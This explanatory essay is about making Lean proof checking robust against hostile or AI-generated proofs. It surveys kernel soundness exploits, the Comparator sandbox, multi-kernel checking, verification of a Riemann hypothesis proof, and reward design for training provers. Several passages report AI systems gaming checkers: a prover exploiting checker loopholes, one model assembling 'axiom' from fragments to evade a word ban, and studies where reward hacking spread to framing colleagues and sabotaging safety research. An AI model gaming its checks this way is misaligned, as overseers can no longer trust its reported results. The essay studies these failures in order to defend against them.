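John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Working separately from the same specification, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

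Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 126 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently. People who work separately still tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Some of the faults, for example, came from awkward geometry, such as angles between points on a line, which several students mishandled in different ways.

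The second program still helped considerably. By their counts, an average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. That is a more than 50-fold improvement, although independent failures would have given nearly 2,000-fold. These were student programs tested on random inputs, and nobody was searching for inputs that would break two at once, so the numbers don't carry over to proof kernels.

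Lean's kernels have also shared bugs. The official kernel and nanoda both accepted the false proof that extracted data from a proposition, so running both would not have caught it. lean4lean inherited the phantom-parameter bug from the official kernel's code.

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture is different because the two bugs it exploited, one in the official kernel and one in an outdated version of nanoda, were independent as far as anyone can tell. Using two checkers still did not prevent it, because a person or a model fitted the second exploit to the first.

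### How comparator checks a proof

A second kernel is only useful if it receives the right theorem and the submitted code can't interfere with it. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs, arranges this. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation in Lean's package index, describes how:

1. The user writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` where the proof should be. The user also lists the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones. The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof.
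2. Comparator builds the challenge inside a sandbox, which limits what the code can change on the computer. The build can read any file but can write only to the project's build folder and to the system's device files.
3. A separate program, lean4export, turns the compiled result into plain text that lists every definition, theorem and proof term. It runs in a tighter sandbox, without access to write to the build folder.
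4. Comparator repeats both steps for the solution.
5. It compares the two exports and checks that every definition behind the theorem's statement is the same in both. This stops a solution from, say, redefining the square root.
6. It finds the axioms that the proof uses and rejects any that the user did not permit.
7. It replays the exported solution through Lean's official kernel and, if the user has switched on the option, through nanoda.

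With the official kernel alone, the user has to assume that it is correct, but with nanoda added, the user only has to assume that at least one of the two kernels is correct. The example configuration leaves nanoda off, so a proof that "passes comparator" may have been checked by only one kernel.

The user also has to write the challenge correctly, trust everything it imports, and avoid compiling the solution beforehand, since that could let the solution alter the challenge. The documentation specifically warns about challenges that leave a definition blank. Suppose the blank should be filled with "true" or "false", depending on whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. A solver could instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so someone has to inspect the answer.

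### What got past it

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) presents a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. A metaprogram planted a malformed number in Lean's memory that ordinary Lean code could not have produced. The kernel's fast arithmetic then returned contradictory results about the number's size. Lean listed only one axiom, a standard one, and the proof also passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, the tool that had confirmed DeepSeek's 49 PutnamBench proofs.

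Comparator rejected the proof. According to Reservoir, SafeVerify compares two compiled Lean files, and loading a compiled file puts its contents directly into memory, including any malformed objects. Exporting writes the number out as text. In this case the text was an ordinary number, and the proof failed for that number. GasStationManager, SafeVerify's developer, released a fix about five and a half hours after Hanson's post.

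Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, had designed it to treat compiled files as malicious. He thought the odd number was a distraction, and that people could build many similar exploits from corrupted files. He also thought the everyday Lean program takes shortcuts that rely on its user meaning well, and that its weakness against a hostile user probably can't be fixed. Another participant, Vlad Tsyrklevich, asked who apart from AI companies would care about gamed proofs. He worried more that opening a stranger's proof in an editor lets that person's code run on his computer.

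The known exploits show that the narrow interface and the second kernel stop different things:

| Fault | Comparator with the official kernel | Comparator with nanoda as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson's malformed number | Rejects | Rejects |
| Hulin's leftover variable | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Phantom parameter, used in the Collatz disproof | Accepted before the fix | Accepted with an outdated nanoda, rejected with a current one |
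| Equality answers that depended on earlier comparisons | Presumably accepted before the fix | Rejects, since nanoda caught both exploits |
| Skipped guard on propositions | Presumably accepted before the fix | Presumably accepted, since nanoda accepted the same false proof |
| Challenge file that misstates the problem | Accepts | Accepts |

Export alone dealt with the first two faults, and a second kernel dealt with the next two if the user kept it up to date. Neither helped with the last two.

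### The Kernel Arena

To make more kernels available, Lean's developers run the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests kernels against one another. They compare kernels because a disagreement about a file may reveal a bug in at least one of them that nobody would have noticed otherwise. Anyone can submit a kernel. A June presentation from Lean (2026) lists the official kernel in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean, among others.

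Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a new kernel written from scratch in Rust, not copied from nanoda. In late November 2026, kiota rejected 95 of the site's 97 files that a kernel must reject and gave no verdict on the other two. It accepted 147 of the 150 files that a kernel should accept, including the whole of mathlib in about 37 minutes. It gave no verdict on the other three, one of which was a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

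Many of the test files that a kernel must reject seem to come from past soundness bugs. One is named `nested-unused-param`, which matches the bug behind the Collatz disproof, and several concern extracting data from propositions. Once somebody finds a bug in one kernel, every other kernel's author can check their own for it. This addresses the weakness that Knight and Leveson found, but only for known mistakes, because kernels that pass the same tests could still share a mistake that no test covers.

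Another 30 files have no single right answer, and kiota accepted 14 of them and rejected 16. Some involve chains of equalities that a sound kernel may fail to verify. Two sound kernels can therefore disagree, so requiring unanimous approval will sometimes reject a valid proof. This is acceptable because the author can usually rewrite the rejected step. A majority vote would avoid most of these rejections, but an attacker would then need to get a false proof past only some of the kernels.

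### Checking the Riemann hypothesis proof

The largest test of this approach came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released his Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Nobody understood the proof well enough to vouch for it. Alpöge himself said, according to Mint, that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

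The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced a day later that the proof was correct. It applied four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, had published eight days before Alpöge's release: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

The first was easier than usual because mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and specialists in Lean and number theory had examined that statement. For the third, volunteers wrote a short file that contained only this statement and imported only mathlib. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche, a kernel with a machine-checked correctness proof, both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement.

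Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the most detailed log of the checks. As unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports, all 175,187 modules compiled and passed a replay through Lean's kernel, and the five main theorems relied only on the three standard axioms. These theorems include a generalized version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland also ran nanoda and con-leche on the exported file, and lean4lean on the modules one by one:

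| Checker | Result in Sutherland's log | Relation to the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nanoda | Accepted the whole export in about 28 minutes | Separate code in Rust |
| con-leche | Accepted the whole export in a little over 3 minutes | Separate code in Lean, with a correctness proof |
| lean4lean | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation | Partly a port of the official kernel |
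| Official kernel | Replayed every module; its recheck of the whole export was still running on 22 November | Reference implementation in C++ |

The last entry doesn't quite fit the joint statement, which had already listed the official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, says that Sutherland's end-to-end check was also unfinished on the 22nd. Someone else may have finished running the official kernel earlier. No check that had finished by then had found an error.

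Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also repeated the checks and found no errors, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Running the same programs again guards against a faulty computer or a dishonest report, but it can't expose a bug in the programs. Sutherland tested the statement differently, by using the theorem to derive other claims known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

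The named checkers represent only about three separate designs, because con-ron, which the joint statement also names, follows con-leche's algorithm, and lean4lean shares code with the official kernel. The joint statement also mentions checkers that third parties had contributed in other languages. A fault in the export program could have invalidated the results of every checker that read the exported file, though not those of the official kernel or lean4lean when they checked the proof module by module. Dozens of people produced the same file, which makes tampering unlikely but would not reveal a bug in the exporter.

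Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a single run of Lean. A false proof would have had to exploit the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche, which has a correctness proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Max and Thomas's bet

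Max and Thomas made their $256 bet about Lean in the autumn of 2026, and it runs for a year from its publication. Max wins if a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result passes comparator and then survives at least 48 hours of scrutiny by two or more experienced Lean programmers. A wrong statement counts as a flaw. The loser will pay the winner's chosen charity.

Max has worked in formal methods for about eight years but does not consider himself an expert on Lean. He points to the cheating that reinforcement learning has produced elsewhere and to his experience in computer security, where attackers regularly defeat assumptions that seemed safe. One of his examples is Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly reading nearby cells. He can imagine an innocent-looking tactic that corrupts memory in a similar way. He also expects models to become good at writing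 code that misleads human readers.

Thomas thinks the Arena might stop such attacks if it collects so many kernels that no exploit can work on all of them. He also hopes for verified sandboxes and for tools that translate complicated definitions into simpler ones that a verified kernel can check. He is betting instead that people will notice an attack, because code that interferes with Lean has to call a few conspicuous functions, which an investigator can often find with a text search. Searching also helps with his worry about huge proofs, since a computer can easily search 17 million lines.

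His argument is strongest for exploits that use metaprograms. It is weaker for a wrong statement, a possibility Thomas concedes he has given little attention. Max could probably win most easily with a wrong statement. OpenAI's first formal theorem about Yang–Mills theory was slightly too weak, and five physicists spent weeks on what it should state. If a model's version of a less famous problem had a similar weakness, two Lean programmers could easily miss it for two days.

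The bet's terms also favour Thomas in a way unrelated to Lean. Max wins only if somebody finds the flaw, so a false proof that fooled everyone for the whole year would count for Thomas. The Riemann proof has attracted far more than two experts, and Max would have a strong claim if someone found a fault in it now. In late November 2026 nobody was known to have found one, and the bet was still open.

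## Does the checker used in training need the same trusted base as the one that gives the final verdict?

Volunteers spent days running several checkers on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the wait did no harm. But a developer training a prover needs verdicts on a thousand attempts every few minutes, and nobody will read most of those proofs.

A hole in the checker also does different damage in the two settings. At final acceptance, it lets through a false theorem that other people may build on. In training, it rewards invalid proofs and teaches the model to cheat, but the developer can repair the damage. When the pass rate of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* jumped near step 80 of training because the model had found loopholes in the checker, Meituan's developers corrected the reward function and resumed training.

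In GasStationManager's May 2025 thread, Jason Rute proposed using a fast checker in training and a more rigorous one for final results, such as benchmark scores. Developers would also run the rigorous checker periodically during training to find bugs in the fast one. Similarly, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lets partial checks guide the search but counts a task as solved only after a fresh check of the finished work. By contrast, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends "maximally strict verification" in the reward itself, because provers will exploit any loophole that earns reward.

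### Training on a checker that is often wrong

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) describes an EPFL experiment with a very loose training checker, which replaced some of Lean's verdicts with guesses from neural networks. This put billions of learned parameters into the trusted base of the reward.

Their prover made 1,024 attempts per training step. Lean and two language models judged each batch at the same time. One model guessed whether each proof was valid, and if a proof passed, the other checked it by predicting the messages Lean would print. The models finished after about 90 seconds. By then Lean had judged about 43% of the attempts, and the models' guesses settled the rest.

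| Source of the reward | Time per training step | miniF2F problems solved with one attempt each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | | 53.8% |
| Lean, up to 60 seconds per proof | 1,050 seconds | 62.4% |
| Lean, up to 13 seconds per proof | 720 seconds | 59.8% |
| Lean and the neural networks | 720 seconds | 62.2% |

Only Lean checked the proofs in the last column, so a bad proof that the networks accepted could not raise the score. The prover trained partly on the networks' predictions did as well as the one trained on Lean's verdicts and took 31% less time per step.

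The networks became easier to fool, accepting 17.8% of invalid proofs at step 25 and 28.9% at step 250. Part of this rise may not be due to reward hacking, because a better prover makes subtler mistakes. But in separate runs with weaker networks, the rate reached 74.1% for one and 99.6% for another, which Milikic and colleagues consider consistent with reward hacking.

The experiment therefore supports Rute's division of labour, at least for proving ability over a short run. Honest work was often rewarded, since about 64% of the attempts that Lean judged in one sample were valid. Milikic and colleagues did not test whether the prover had picked up bad habits outside mathematics.

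### Does practice at cheating spread?

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that language models that learned to cheat on coding tests also cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. The researchers had told the models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents added to the training text, and then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training.

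The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with four open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used programming problems with three built-in exploits and averaged several tests of misbehaviour into one score. The models usually learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The highest score was 6.4% among runs where the prompt described the exploits and 12.8% among runs where documents described them. A run that accidentally combined the two scored 14.8%.

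Most of the two higher scores came from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague for misconduct. The worst model framed the colleague 71% of the time. However, the largest model scored lower after the combined training than before it, and the documents alone raised two models' scores before any reinforcement learning.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. When the prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the model still cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that didn't.

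Jose and Stastny then tried to instil that attitude beforehand with about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model endorsed the attitude when asked, but after training it was more misaligned (its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55) than a model that had not read the documents (0.25 to 0.36). So the effect depends on what a model has learned to associate with cheating, and developers can't yet control that reliably.

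None of these studies trained a model against a proof checker, and several differences make it hard to apply them to provers:

- The researchers told the models about the exploits, and Golechha and colleagues' prompts also asked them not to use them. DeepSeek's small prover had no such warning about `apply?`.
- Nearly every attempt in Jose and Stastny's final models was a cheat, whereas users found one hollow proof among DeepSeek's 439 for miniF2F.
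- A specialised prover that writes only Lean has no chance to frame a colleague. The concern is greater for a general assistant that also trains on proofs.

A model's skill at exploiting checkers may transfer more easily than its tendency to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker, plus one secure checker. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used the others more often, whether or not they were asked to cheat, while Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when asked. A prover trained against a loose checker might therefore be better at attacking the strict one that gives the final verdict.

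### What strict checking costs

The best figures on cost come from Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, which describes a checking service run by the company Axiom Math. They ran three strict checkers on the same 1,000 requests from real users:

| Checker | Median time per proof | Average time per proof | No verdict within 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AXLE | 0.97 seconds | 9 seconds | 0 |
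| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 37 seconds | 1 |
| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 151 seconds | 62 |

AXLE is fast partly because it keeps mathlib loaded between requests. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that keeping it loaded saves about 10 seconds per check. AXLE also runs each request in its own sandboxed process, with little slowdown. In a separate test of plain compilation, it handled 2.09 proofs per second, compared with 2.13 for Kimina Lean Server, which reuses its processes.

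The other two checkers reload the library each time and recheck every declaration with the kernel. AXLE skips this step, so it accepts a proof of False that a metaprogram has added without a kernel check. Xin and colleagues argue that skipping the step rarely matters for AI-generated proofs, and AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests that both decided. But only 58 of those were acceptances. If 5% of accepted proofs had been fakes, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance of finding none in a sample of 58.

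Even the slow checker takes very little time at final acceptance. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) reports that Lean's kernel took 155 seconds to accept a 7,384-line project in Comparator's sandbox.

In Milikic and colleagues' training, Lean's ordinary checks already took about 420 of the 1,050 seconds in each step. Developers limit the delay by giving up on slow proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* scored any proof that took longer than 15 seconds to check as a failure. Some of those failures are probably correct proofs. When Milikic and colleagues gave 870 timed-out proofs up to 10 minutes each, 797 finished, and 58% of those were valid. A slower checker with the same time limit would reject more honest proofs, which would make cheating relatively more rewarding.

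Another way to tighten a fast checker is to restrict what the prover may write. Milikic and colleagues banned words such as `sorry`, `axiom` and `unsafe`, and fixed the list of imports, but they allowed metaprograms and the tactic that trusts compiled code. Word bans are easy to evade. According to Xin and colleagues, a coding agent in a test by the company Math Inc. assembled the word "axiom" from "ax" and "iom" inside a metaprogram, then used the axiom to prove its theorem. Listing the axioms behind the theorem exposes this trick. Banning metaprograms would also stop it, but large formalizations need them.

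### Rechecking only what the fast checker accepts

A developer can have most of the protection of strict checking without paying for it on every attempt. The fast checker judges everything, and a small kernel, or another strict checker, rechecks only the proofs that pass. An attempt earns the reward only if both accept it, so a hole in the fast checker alone earns nothing. If the fast check takes time f, the strict check takes time k, and the fast checker accepts a share r of the attempts, then:

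Average time per attempt = f + r × k

With AXLE as the fast checker and Comparator as the strict one, f is about 9 seconds and k about 151:

| Source of the acceptance rate | Share accepted | Recheck accepted proofs | Strict check of everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests to AXLE | 5.8% | 18 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Attempts at ProofNet, a set of university-level theorems | 9% | 23 seconds | 151 seconds |
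| Milikic and colleagues' training | 64% | 106 seconds | 151 seconds |

The first row probably overstates the cost, because at most one of Comparator's 62 timeouts was on a proof that AXLE had accepted. The other rows assume that those proofs would take as long to check as AXLE's.

Rechecking therefore adds the least time on hard theorems, where few attempts pass and cheating gives the largest advantage. On easier problems it can more than double the length of a training step. With 1,024 attempts per step and 64 proofs checked at a time, rechecking 64% of the attempts would add about 26 minutes to a step that took EPFL 17.5 minutes. Rechecking 5.8% would add a little over two minutes.

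The recheck has to happen before the model receives its reward. Vamshi and Yang's audit corrected their benchmark scores but came too late to keep false proofs from guiding their tree search.

### Auditing a random share

When many attempts pass, a developer can recheck a random share a of the accepted proofs and punish the cheats. Suppose an accepted proof earns 1, and a cheat that the audit catches earns −L instead. An honest attempt succeeds with probability s, so it earns s on average. A cheat that always fools the fast checker earns (1 − a) − aL on average. Cheating stops paying when this is less than s, which gives:

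L > (1 − a − s)/a

If the developer audits 5% of the accepted proofs and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the penalty must exceed 15 times the reward for a proof (0.75/0.05).

| Share audited | Penalty needed if honest attempts never succeed | If they succeed 20% of the time | If they succeed 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 | 79 | 49 |
| 5% | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| 20% | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
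| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

These penalties are large by current standards. The largest that Milikic and colleagues used in training was 0.5, for output that their filter rejected.

False alarms do more harm when penalties are large. SafeVerify rejected 7 of the 58 proofs that both AXLE and Comparator accepted, because it mishandled the names of private helper lemmas. If SafeVerify audited 5% of proofs and each rejection carried a penalty of 15, a correct proof that it wrongly rejects would earn 0.2 on average instead of 1, and training would teach the model to avoid private lemmas.

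The formula also assumes that training maximizes the average reward, which standard GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, doesn't quite do. If an unnoticed cheat is the only success among 32 attempts at a hopeless theorem, it gets a weight of about +5.6. If the audit catches it, its weight is about −5.6 whether the penalty is 15 or 15,000, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty. With a 5% audit the average weight is still about +5, so training reinforces the cheat. A developer could stop dividing by the standard deviation, or recheck every accepted proof of theorems that the model seldom proves, since there will be few such proofs.

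Both remedies assume that the strict checker catches cheats. If it catches only half of them, a 5% audit works like a 2.5% audit, and the penalty needed in the example rises from 15 to 31. If a cheat exploits a bug that the strict checker shares, no penalty helps. Training would then discourage the exploits that the strict checker catches and leave the others, as canaries might. Because the scheme depends on the strict checker's verdicts, a small kernel is valuable in training even if it checks only a few proofs.

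### When a larger trusted base is acceptable

On easy theorems, cheating gains little over honest work. If honest attempts succeed 64% of the time, auditing 5% of proofs requires a penalty of about 6 to deter cheating, and auditing 36% requires none. A fast checker with occasional rechecks is a reasonable choice here. But the developer has to keep monitoring the mix of problems, because training loops that remove solved theorems leave the hard ones.

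A larger trusted base is also easier to justify when someone will read the proof. GasStationManager did this, with help from OpenAI's o3, for one of Kimina-Prover's proofs that rely on compiled code. A larger base also adds little risk when the theorem is about a program that people will run, because anyone who runs a compiled program already depends on the compiler. For a theorem in pure mathematics, trusting the compiler adds a risk that a slower proof might avoid.

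Low stakes can also justify a larger trusted base, as when an agent tries dozens of partial proofs and a strict checker will judge the finished one. The stakes are higher for a public claim to have solved an open problem, and Hatfield planned to add Comparator to the grading script for his benchmark of open conjectures. A training run is low-stakes only if the model's later uses are too. If the model will write code or act as an assistant, the developer also has to consider what else it might learn from being rewarded for a false proof.
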